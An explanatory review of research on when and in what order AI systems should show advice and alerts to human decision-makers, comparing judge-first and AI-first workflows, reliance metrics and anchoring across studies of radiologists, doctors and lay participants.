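# Timing and sequencing of AI alerts and recommendations in human-AI teams

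## What does it mean to time an AI's advice well?

Timing AI advice means deciding when, in what order and how often an AI system should address the people who work with it. This matters whenever a person makes the final decision and a machine proposes answers or raises warnings, an arrangement researchers call a human-AI team. A recommendation, or advice, is an output that proposes an answer or action. An alert is an unrequested signal that something needs attention now or soon.

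Reading X-rays is a good example of a task where a designer has to decide when to show the AI's advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) worked with veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists decided which of 33 possible findings were present in each X-ray image of a dog. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more. The triangles appeared either with the image or only after the radiologist had entered a diagnosis and clicked a button.

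Using a tool like this in daily work involves more choices. It could mark every image, only those where its answer differs from the radiologist's, or only those where the radiologist asks. If it detects a collapsed lung on an image twentieth in the queue, it could immediately show a message over the image on the screen, or wait a minute or so until the radiologist signs off the current report. These choices change what the radiologist has already seen, concluded and written down when the software's answer arrives, but they don't affect the software's accuracy.

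### Moment, order and frequency

"Timing" covers three things here. The first is when a message arrives, either by the clock or in the flow of work. A warning that a patient is getting worse may come six hours or ten minutes ahead. A writing assistant may offer a correction mid-sentence or after the writer has saved the document. Saving is a breakpoint, a natural pause between two parts of a task.

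A separate matter is order, or whether people form their own judgment before or after they see the AI's. Many later papers use Fogliato and colleagues' names for the two basic arrangements. In a one-step workflow, the person sees the case and the AI's answer together. In a two-step workflow, the person records a provisional answer, then sees the AI's answer and may revise. Other papers use different names for roughly the same pair. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses "concurrent" and "sequential" protocols, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) uses "AI-first" and "human-first" decisions, and *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025), a review from Johns Hopkins University, uses "AI-first" and "AI-follow" assistance.

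Each workflow has reasonable arguments in its favor, even without experimental evidence. The one-step version gives the decision-maker all the information from the start, and nobody has to go back over finished work. Its critics worry about anchoring, in which the first answer people see influences their later judgment. This matters most when that first answer is wrong. The two-step version produces at least one judgment that the AI has not influenced. But people must then reconsider a decision they thought was final, and they may be reluctant to do so even when the AI's conflicting advice is well founded.

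Frequency is how often the messages come. The simplest policy is to give advice on every case. On-demand advice appears only if the person asks for it, and conditional advice only if the person's first answer differs from the AI's.

A designer can change one of these without changing the others, though it takes some care. For example, deliberately delaying the display of the AI's answer changes when the advice arrives without requiring the user to commit to a provisional answer. Conditional advice depends on order, because the software cannot check whether the two answers differ until the person has given one. Switching from the one-step to the two-step workflow reverses the order, but it also delays the advice and puts the person's own answer on record, which may make that answer harder to abandon. If such a switch changes people's decisions, any of these three changes could be the reason.

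### From one decision to weeks of use

The shortest time scale is a single decision, which may take seconds or minutes. The radiologist looking at one image with one set of red triangles is making such a decision, and most of the argument about one-step and two-step workflows is about decisions at this scale.

A task, such as a night shift, a meeting or an afternoon of programming, is longer and usually involves many decisions, so the stage of the work begins to matter. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a paper on creative work in teams, treats the timing of access to an AI assistant as something managers can set. It distinguishes a team that has the assistant while it is still collecting options from one that gets it later. An intervention is a message sent during a task to change what a person or team is doing. Even if its content is sound, it can arrive after the group has moved on.

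Over weeks of use, people form habits and opinions about the system. Advice that a new user needs on every case may annoy the same user in the third month. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a human-AI team into four phases: formation, task and role development, team development, and improvement.

The best choice for a single decision can be a mistake over a series of decisions. *When not to help* (2025) illustrates this with a simple mathematical model. At each step, the AI either gives advice or withholds it, and the person either follows the advice or ignores it and decides alone. The model assumes that the advice is always correct, so giving it cannot hurt within a single step, because a person who follows it is right and a person who ignores it is no worse off. Any reason to withhold advice must therefore come from its effect on how much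 attention the person pays to later advice. The best-known concern of this kind is alert fatigue, in which people respond less as they receive more alerts.

### Trust and reliance

Trust and reliance mean different things here, although people often use the words almost interchangeably. Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on the AI, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales. Reliance is how much the person's decisions follow the AI's advice, whatever they say they believe.

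The distinction between trust and reliance owes much to Lee and See's (2004) *Trust in automation*, a review that covered autopilots and factory controls. They treated trust as an attitude towards a machine or another person when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may or may not follow. An operator can trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis point out that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Timing alone can keep trust from leading to reliance. For example, a doctor may trust a piece of software but not rely on it because its answer comes after the report has gone out.

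*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which is closer to an intention than to a belief. Lee and See had argued against including intentions in the definition, because workload and self-confidence also shape what people intend and do. Their argument seems right for questions of timing, since designers often want to study workload at the moment a message arrives.

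Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See gave examples of both from older machines. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, although *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has never defined the term well.

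For a question with two possible answers, everything turns on the cases where the person and the AI start out in disagreement:

| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers cannot infer reliance, since the person might have given the same answer without the AI. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that counts a wrong final answer matching wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake unaided. A newer method excludes such cases, but it needs a first answer from the person, so it cannot be used in a one-step workflow.

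Even when an AI is more accurate than the person it advises, more reliance on it is not always better, because the result also depends on which advice the person follows. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no findings, and the AI is right on 70 of them and the doctor on 30. A doctor who always defers to the AI is right 70 times. A doctor who defers on 70 findings chosen at random can expect to be right about 58 times (49 from following the AI and 9 from holding firm). A doctor who defers on exactly the 70 findings where the AI is right gets all 100 right, while relying on the AI just as often as the doctor who chose at random.

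The example also shows a problem with the usual definition of over-reliance. The doctor who always gives way to the AI makes 30 errors, all of which count as over-reliance. The doctor who picks at random makes 21 errors of that kind and another 21 by rejecting good advice. Judged by over-reliance alone, the second doctor looks better despite giving 12 fewer correct answers. Yet always giving way is the best anyone could do if nothing in the images or the AI's output helps to tell its good calls from its bad ones.

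Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, built a definition that avoids this trap. They define the level of reliance as a conditional probability:

reliance = P(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance is that of an ideal decision-maker, who has the same information as the real one, interprets it perfectly and chooses the option with the best expected result. Over-reliance is reliance above that level, and under-reliance is reliance below it. Guo and colleagues split the shortfall from the ideal decision-maker's performance into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions, and it accounts for the whole gap between the doctor with 58 correct answers and the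 doctor with 100, if the ideal decision-maker could have told the cases apart. They measure both losses by the payoff at stake, so choosing the worse of two nearly equal options adds little to either.

Most experiments still count over-reliance case by case, partly because it is easier. Under the framework, however, advice is well timed when people decide better with it at that point than they would have at another, after accounting for the time and attention it takes. A schedule that makes people accept more advice does not help if they should have rejected the additional advice. A more demanding standard is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

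### Weight of advice

Many judgments are quantities, such as a price, a dose or a probability, and people can then follow advice part of the way. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI estimate − first estimate)

Say a doctor expects a patient to stay in hospital for 4 days. The AI estimates 8 days, and the doctor settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 4) / (8 − 4) = 0.25, so the doctor has moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect on the estimate, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted the AI's figure. The formula also works when the AI's estimate is lower than the doctor's. If the AI had estimated 2 days and the doctor had settled on 3, the weight would be (3 − 4) / (2 − 4) = 0.5.

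The measure is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close together, small revisions produce large weights. For example, a doctor who starts at 4, sees an AI estimate of 5 and ends at 6 has a weight of 2. A doctor who moves away from the advice has a negative weight.

More importantly, the formula measures how much the AI influenced the doctor, not whether that influence helped. In the first example, the doctor moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate. That was a mistake if the patient goes home after 4 days, and too small a move if the patient stays for 8. The formula also requires a first estimate, so it only works in a two-step workflow where people answer before they see the AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also lists two simpler measures. Switching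 is how often people replace their first answer with the AI's, so it requires a two-step workflow too. Agreement is how often the final answer matches the AI's. It can be measured in any workflow, but it can't be used to tell whether the AI persuaded people or they would have given the same answer anyway.

### Where the question came from

The study of order grew out of research on how people take advice from each other. In 1995 the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley published work on what was later known as the judge-advisor system, in which one person, the judge, receives advice from another and makes the decision. Later studies gave the adviser's role to an AI. In one such study, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants made predictions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They first gave a prediction and their confidence in it,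 then read the predictions of one or more AI advisers with a short explanation of each, and then gave a final prediction.

Before researchers studied the timing of AI advice, engineers working on aircraft, hospitals and nuclear plants had to decide how early an alarm should sound and how many false alarms an operator would tolerate before ignoring true ones.

Research on interruptions added another consideration, the effort it takes to stop a task and later resume it. Most of this research studied office work rather than how people use advice, but Fogliato and colleagues saw a connection. A radiologist who has finished a diagnosis and must then reconsider it in light of the AI's answer has in effect been interrupted, and has to pick up their reasoning on a case they had already closed.

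## Should people judge first or see the AI's answer first?

In most experiments that compare the two orders, people who judge a case before seeing an AI's answer follow that answer less than people who see it from the start. Results are mixed on whether judging first leads to better decisions. That seems to depend on how accurate the AI is and on whether people who have already committed to an answer will change their minds when they should.

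### Early experiments with online workers

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports one of the larger early comparisons. Green and Chen recruited online workers for two prediction tasks. In the bail task, 1,156 people estimated the chance that a defendant released before trial would be rearrested or fail to appear in court. In the loan task, 732 people estimated the chance that a borrower would default. Everyone read 40 short profiles and gave each an estimate from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10.

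Some participants used a one-step workflow, with a statistical model's estimate beside the profile, and others used a two-step workflow. A control group never saw the model. Each estimate earned a score:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a borrower who repays the loan, an estimate of 0% scores 1, an estimate of 50% scores 0.75 and an estimate of 100% scores 0. The average scores were as follows:

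| | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Two-step workflow, first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| One-step workflow | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Two-step workflow, final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

The two-step group did better than the one-step group in both tasks. The differences were statistically significant but tiny. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, and a value of 0.2 conventionally counts as small. It was 0.03 for bail and 0.05 for loans.

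The first estimates of the two-step group are more surprising. These people did better than the control group and almost as well as the one-step group, even though they had not yet seen the model's figure for the case in front of them. Green and Chen attribute this to training, since people who had seen the model's estimates for earlier cases made better estimates on later ones. Some of the benefit of judging first therefore built up over the 40 cases, and an experiment with only one or two decisions per person would miss it.

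It's also unclear whether judging first helped here by making people resist the model. Across the experiment's conditions, average scores were higher where people matched the model's figure more often, as one would expect when the model is better than the people using it.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found a clearer advantage to answering first when the AI was wrong. Their participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it to lower the meal's carbohydrate while keeping a similar taste. According to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people who answered before seeing a wrong suggestion did better than people who saw it at once, and followed it less. The wrong suggestion still influenced both groups. Buçinca and colleagues regarded the early answer as a "cognitive forcing function", a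 step that makes people think a problem through before they can take a shortcut. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, note that participants liked designs of this kind less than a simple display of the AI's suggestion with an explanation.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their answers

Nineteen veterinary radiologists completed Fogliato and colleagues' study, 11 in the one-step workflow and 8 in the two-step workflow. The task was a version of their daily work. They all read the same 40 X-rays, which the researchers had picked partly because other radiologists disagreed about them. A finding counted as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

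The AI was right on 94% of the findings, the one-step group on 91% and the two-step group on 90%. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed every finding that was present in the dogs.

The AI's red triangles give a better idea of its influence. When a finding had a triangle beside it, the one-step group reported it 71% of the time and the two-step group 65% of the time. The p-value was 0.07, below the researchers' threshold of 0.1 but above the usual 0.05. The researchers also compared findings just below and just above 60% likelihood, the cutoff at which a triangle appeared. The AI's estimates for these findings hardly differ, so any jump in how often radiologists reported them is probably due to the triangle. The rate rose from 20% just below the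 cutoff to 48% just above it in the one-step group, and from 25% to 40% in the two-step group.

The two-step radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after the triangles appeared. Even where they had disagreed with the AI, they changed only about 5% of their answers. Their final answers were therefore nearly the same as they would have been without the AI.

Fogliato and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong advice, using the findings that radiologists are least likely to disagree about. When the AI was right, the one-step group was 96% accurate and the two-step group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. So the radiologists who judged first were less swayed by the AI's mistakes, but they benefited less from its correct answers. The study was too small to show which workflow was more accurate overall.

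Order mattered less for flagged findings that needed immediate care, of which the one-step group reported 67% and the two-step group 65%. For less urgent flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have put more effort into the critical findings and paid less attention to the triangles. But they made this comparison only after seeing the main results, so the result is tentative.

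### When the AI is wrong about a defendant

Agudo and colleagues designed two experiments in which an AI made mistakes. In the first, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The fictional AI gave the right verdict in the first two cases and the opposite of what the witnesses suggested in the third.

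One group saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment on a new screen. The other group gave their own judgment first, then saw the AI's verdict and confirmed or changed it.

In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first gave the right judgment, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the AI's wrong verdict. But the group that judged first had not yet seen the AI's mistake, so this gap doesn't show that judging first protects people from a faulty AI. Once they had seen the mistake and had to confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right. In the group that saw the AI first, 34% were right at the same step, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

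Few people adopted the AI's wrong verdict outright: 10 of the 74 who judged first and 15 of the 76 who saw the AI first. Most of the others who got the case wrong settled on "medium". They noticed the AI's verdict didn't fit the evidence, but the verdict still made them less sure of what the evidence showed.

Seeing the AI's verdicts first did help people in the two cases where the AI was right. Of the people who had already seen them, 63% judged both cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't.

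That benefit disappeared in the second experiment, but the harm from wrong verdicts remained. The experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, and the AI's verdict was wrong in three of them. This time people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who hadn't seen the AI's verdict and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the average was 80 among people who hadn't seen the verdict and 71 among those who had.

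Again, the advantage didn't last. When people had to confirm or change the AI's verdict, 31% of those who had judged first got all three of these cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the AI's verdict first. A wrong answer from an AI can evidently spoil a later judgment, and in these experiments judging first gave people little protection. Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first and use the AI for a second opinion, but they add that an outside auditor or committee should make the final decision when the two disagree.

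### Newer experiments with doctors

The strongest result in favor of judging first comes from *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment published in *Management Science*. Physicians thought aloud as they made diagnoses under one of three conditions. They did best when the AI's advice came after their initial diagnosis, less well when it came with the clinical information, and worst with no advice.

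These physicians used the AI very differently from the veterinary radiologists. Those who diagnosed first were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, rather than just following the AI less, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their initial diagnosis. In Guo and colleagues' framework, this would be a smaller discrimination loss, which is the loss from following advice on the wrong occasions.

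A randomized trial with 70 US doctors leaned slightly the other way. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used a customized version of GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others answered using ordinary reference sources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

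In a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85% on average. Those who judged first scored 75% before seeing the AI's answer and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%. The three-point gap between the groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only designed to detect a gap of about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. These matter most to a patient but make up only part of the scoring. Order was also not the only difference between the groups. The software automatically showed doctors who judged first a comparison of their answers with the AI's, while the others could choose whether to see it.

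Unlike the radiologists, these doctors revised their answers after seeing the AI's second opinion. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The AI explained its reasoning and commented on theirs, which may have made it easier for them to change an answer than a red triangle did for the radiologists.

People without expert training can also benefit from seeing an AI's answer after making their own judgment. Spillner and colleagues asked 283 online participants to predict which university students would drop out, with help from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases (73%). The participants were right 65.5% of the time before they saw the AI's suggestion and 72.3% of the time afterwards, nearly matching the AI's accuracy. The researchers also tested a one-step workflow but left it out of this analysis, so the result does not show whether people who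 judge first benefit more than those who don't.

### Liars on a game show

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, studied the order of human judgment and AI advice using clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. In its final round, two contestants talk briefly and then secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

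People are poor at spotting which contestants will steal. In a preliminary experiment, viewers predicted contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time. An algorithm that used contestants' facial expressions, speech and other details, such as age and the size of the prize, was right 65.6% of the time.

In the main experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. Two groups were told that an algorithm had flagged the contestant in four of the clips, two as very likely to steal and two as very unlikely. Three of the four flags were right. One group saw the flag before the clip. The other watched the clip, thought about their guess, and then saw the flag on the screen where they entered the guess. A third group saw no flags.

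Viewers' estimates for the two kinds of clip differed by 6 percentage points without flags, 16 points with flags shown after the clip, and 38 points with flags shown before it. Early flags also raised the share of correct predictions over all 20 clips by about 5 points, while late flags raised it by 1 point, which was not significant. But people in the late-flag group never wrote down a first guess, so this is a weaker version of judging first than the other experiments used. Recording an answer could make people hold on to it more firmly.

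### The results side by side

The table compares judging first with seeing the AI's answer first. Where an effect has two figures, the one for judging first comes first. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| Study | People | AI compared with people alone | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | 1,156 and 732 online workers | Better: 0.803 v. 0.750 (bail), 0.823 v. 0.757 (loans) | — | — | Very slightly higher |
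| Buçinca and colleagues | People choosing food substitutes | — | — | Followed it less, did better | — |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | Better: 94% v. about 90% | Less accurate: 94% v. 96% | More accurate: 66% v. 62% | No clear difference: 90% v. 91% |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 laypeople | AI right in 2 of 3 cases | Own judgments worse: 35% v. 63% right in both cases | Own judgments better: 66% v. 37%. With the AI's verdict on screen, no clear difference: 43% v. 34% | — |
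| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | 260 laypeople | AI right in 6 of 9 cases | No clear difference | Own judgments better. With the AI's verdict on screen, no clear difference: 31% v. 30% right in all three cases | — |
| *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* | Physicians | — | Gained more from good advice that contradicted them | Better at telling it from correct advice | Higher |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors | Better: 87% v. 75% | — | — | No clear difference: 82% v. 85%. Lower on final diagnosis and next steps |
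| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 597 online participants | Better: 66% v. 54% | — | — | Smaller gain from flags: 1 point v. 5 points |

The most consistent result is that people rely less on the AI when they judge first. Studies have found this with radiologists, game-show viewers and people choosing ingredients. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also found it when they sorted 13 earlier studies by the timing of the advice. An algorithm's advice affected what people did in all nine studies where they saw it before forming a judgment, but had little or no effect in the four where they saw it afterwards. For example, restaurant inspectors who had already ranked the places they wanted to visit largely ignored an algorithm's ranking. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differed in their participants, tasks and ways of measuring influence.

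There are exceptions. Agudo and colleagues found that the order made no significant difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong verdicts. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, also led by Fogliato, in which laypeople showed no sign of anchoring and did equally well whether they judged first or saw the AI's answer first.

Judging first has a much less predictable effect on accuracy. Accuracy rose in the *Management Science* experiment, rose very slightly in Green and Chen's, and showed no clear change in several others. In the game-show experiment, people did better when they saw the advice first.

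### When does following the AI less pay off?

Some of this disagreement is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an AI is right in a share *q* of cases. By judging first, people lose some accuracy in those cases, because they ignore more good advice. Call this loss *C*. They gain some accuracy in the cases where the AI is wrong. Call this gain *W*. Then:

change in accuracy from judging first = (1 − q) × W − q × C

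If *C* is positive, judging first helps overall only when *W* / *C* is greater than *q* / (1 − *q*). If the AI is right two-thirds of the time, as in Agudo and colleagues' experiments, the gain from judging first when the AI is wrong must be more than twice the loss when it is right. If the AI is right 94% of the time, the gain must be almost 16 times the loss.

For the veterinary radiologists, *C* was 2 percentage points and *W* was 4. If the AI is right on 94 findings out of 100, judging first loses about 1.9 correct answers and gains about 0.2. If the AI were right on only 50, judging first would lose 1 correct answer and gain 2. This is only a rough illustration, because the 2 and 4 points come from the clearest findings and have sizeable margins of error, but it shows that the same change in behavior can be harmful with one AI and helpful with another. The case for judging first therefore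 weakens as AI systems improve, at least where people respond by discounting all advice alike.

Judging first doesn't always make people resist good advice. The physicians in the *Management Science* experiment made better use of good advice when they had judged first, so for them judging first may have had no downside. The studies mainly disagree about what a first judgment does. If it helps people examine the AI's answer, they can benefit both when the AI is right and when it is wrong. If it mainly makes them defend what they have already said, they miss out on good advice.

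The formula also gives all mistakes equal weight, but they are rarely equally serious. A hospital might accept a small fall in overall accuracy to avoid a few disastrous errors that a doctor working alone would never have made. Having doctors judge first would then be worthwhile even with a very accurate AI, provided that doing so prevented those errors.

### The case for showing the AI's answer first

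People may hardly use late advice, which is the simplest argument for giving it early. The radiologists' AI was more accurate than they were, yet those who had already answered kept about 95% of their answers when it disagreed. Anyone who installs such a tool as a safety check should find out how often it changes a decision.

Early advice can also correct a human bias. The game-show viewers were too ready to believe that contestants would split. Among the clips that the algorithm rated as very likely to end in a steal, viewers without flags predicted the choice correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance. Early flags raised this to 61%, while late flags raised it to 47%, a gain that was not statistically significant. Where the algorithm expected a split, viewers were already right 63% of the time, and even early flags made no significant difference. The advice was therefore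 most useful where people's own instincts misled them, and most of that benefit was lost when it arrived after the clip. Viewers who saw the flags early still relied on them too little, since following every flag would have made them right three times out of four.

Other biases may be a reason for people to judge first. In Green and Chen's bail task, participants tended to adjust the model's estimate up for black defendants and down for white defendants. The gap between these adjustments was 2.3 percentage points in the one-step workflow, where participants saw the model's estimate from the start, and 0.6 points in the two-step workflow, where they made their own estimate first. Judging first therefore seems to have reduced the bias.

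People also tend to prefer early advice. The radiologists in the one-step workflow rated the AI as more useful and felt more strongly that it made them faster and more confident. They were mostly wrong about the speed, since both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. Everett and colleagues' doctors averaged about 10.5 minutes per case when they saw the AI first and 11.5 minutes when they saw it second, a difference that was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. On this evidence, judging first adds little time, so time alone is not much of a reason to avoid it.

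Disagreement with the AI may be easier to handle when its answer is there from the start. Radiologists in the one-step workflow were more likely to say they would ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. *The Devil's Advocate*, a study of 30 experienced physiatrists (doctors who specialize in rehabilitation), argues that advice arriving after a doctor has reached a conclusion invites a direct comparison, and that a senior doctor may take a contradiction as a challenge to their authority.

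A newer argument is that a language model may drift towards a doctor's answer after reading it. Everett and colleagues saw this in a sample of 58 cases, even though they had told the model to disregard the doctor's input. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, compared with 3% when it went first. Some of that difference could have other causes, but a doctor who hears their own diagnoses repeated may mistake this for independent confirmation. To prevent this while still having the doctor judge first, the software can analyze the case before it receives the doctor's answer and hide the result until the doctor has finished.

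## Why does the same advice carry more weight at one moment than another?

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why people follow an AI's answer more when they see it early. People who see the answer first may anchor on it, or may search the evidence less once they have an answer. People who have already judged the case may stick with their own answer because reopening a judgment takes effort and can be uncomfortable, or because stating a view made them more confident in it.

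Several of these explanations could apply at once, but they need different remedies. More time may help someone anchored on the AI's answer to move away from it, while someone who has stopped looking may need a reason to look again.

### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Psychologists often explain anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start from the first answer they see, move away from it as they consider the evidence, and stop when they reach something plausible. Adjusting takes effort, so people who are short of time should stop sooner and end up closer to the anchor.

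Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, put the idea into a formula for questions with two possible answers. A person gives each answer *y* a score proportional to:

P(evidence | *y*)^α × P(AI's answer | *y*)^β × P(*y*)^γ

The first term is how well the evidence fits *y*. The second is how likely the AI would be to answer as it did if *y* were true, and the third is how likely the person thought *y* was beforehand. For a perfectly rational person, all three exponents equal 1. If β, the exponent on the second term, is above 1, the person is anchoring on the AI and gives its answer too much weight. If γ, the exponent on the third term, is above 1, the person has confirmation bias and gives too much weight to what they already believed. On this account, showing advice early risks raising β, while having the person judge before seeing the advice risks raising γ.

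The first experiment tested whether extra time weakens the anchor. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. They practiced on 15 students, for whom the AI was right 85% of the time. They then judged 36 more with the AI's prediction on screen from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and could not move on early.

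For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had. Seven of those 28 predictions were also wrong, so extra time seems to have helped mainly where people knew enough to spot the mistake.

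The extra time in this experiment came after the AI's answer appeared. *Raising the Stakes* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) describes it as a delay before the advice. That would be a different remedy, because people would then have time to think before seeing an answer that could anchor them.

Extra time looked like a weak remedy in Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, with 479 people. They gave one group 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high, so that people had more time when the AI most needed checking. This group was right 61.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people who had a fixed time for every student and 61.9% for people who worked without the AI.

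When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people working alone got 61.8% of cases right, while people who saw the AI's answer got 37.5% right. Both groups had 25 seconds. Another group had the same time limits but could also see whether the AI's confidence was high or low, and they got 43.8% right. Since extra time alone had barely helped, the confidence label probably accounts for most of the improvement, although no group saw the label without the extra time.

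### Experts against the clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied time pressure with 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. Participants estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images twice, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a 10-second countdown ran for half of the images.

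The researchers used a regression to estimate how much the AI's figure and the expert's own earlier figure each contributed to the final answer. These estimates can be read much like the weight of advice. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Time pressure therefore seems to modestly increase the AI's influence on experts too.

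A weight near 0.5 is sensible when the two estimates are independent and of similar quality, since it averages them. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

The AI did more harm when the question was whether tumor cells made up at least 25% of the sample, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the right side of that line followed the AI to the wrong side. Only 29 estimates moved the other way. Time pressure made these mistakes larger but no more common. They split evenly between images with and without the countdown, but their average error was 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without.

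The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The AI may not explain all of that gap, because an expert who is far off the first time will often do better on a second look, and no group estimated the images twice without the AI. The AI's figure was on the screen from the start of every case in the second round, so the experiment tested time pressure but did not compare early advice with late advice.

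### Do people look less once they have an answer?

Eye tracking is a direct way to study this question. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze of three radiologists as they read 180 chest X-rays twice, once with boxes around suspected nodules and once without. The radiologists believed the boxes came from an AI, but the researchers had made them and set them to be right 80% of the time.

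On images with a correctly placed box, the radiologists looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner. But they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs, the opposite of the pattern expected if the box had reduced their search. Matsumoto and colleagues contrast this result with an earlier mammography study, in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the suspicious areas and covered less of the breast. Those radiologists were also more accurate, so searching less is not necessarily harmful.

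This was a small pilot, and all three radiologists read the images with boxes first, so part of the difference could be due to practice. The eye-tracking analysis also covered only images with a correct box, but searching less should do the most harm when the AI misses something or marks the wrong place. The radiologists' answers on 12 images with no nodule and a false box suggest that people differ a lot in how much a wrong box misleads them. One radiologist got seven of these right without the boxes but only two with them. The other two got all 12 right without the boxes, and 11 and 10 with them.

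### What changes after a person has answered

Experiments that don't involve AI suggest that making a choice changes how people treat later evidence. In *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, people saw two streams of evidence and then gave an estimate. In some trials, they also had to make a choice after the first stream and before the second. The second stream influenced their estimates less in those trials. People saw a second stream either way, so the choice itself seems to matter, not just the order of the evidence.

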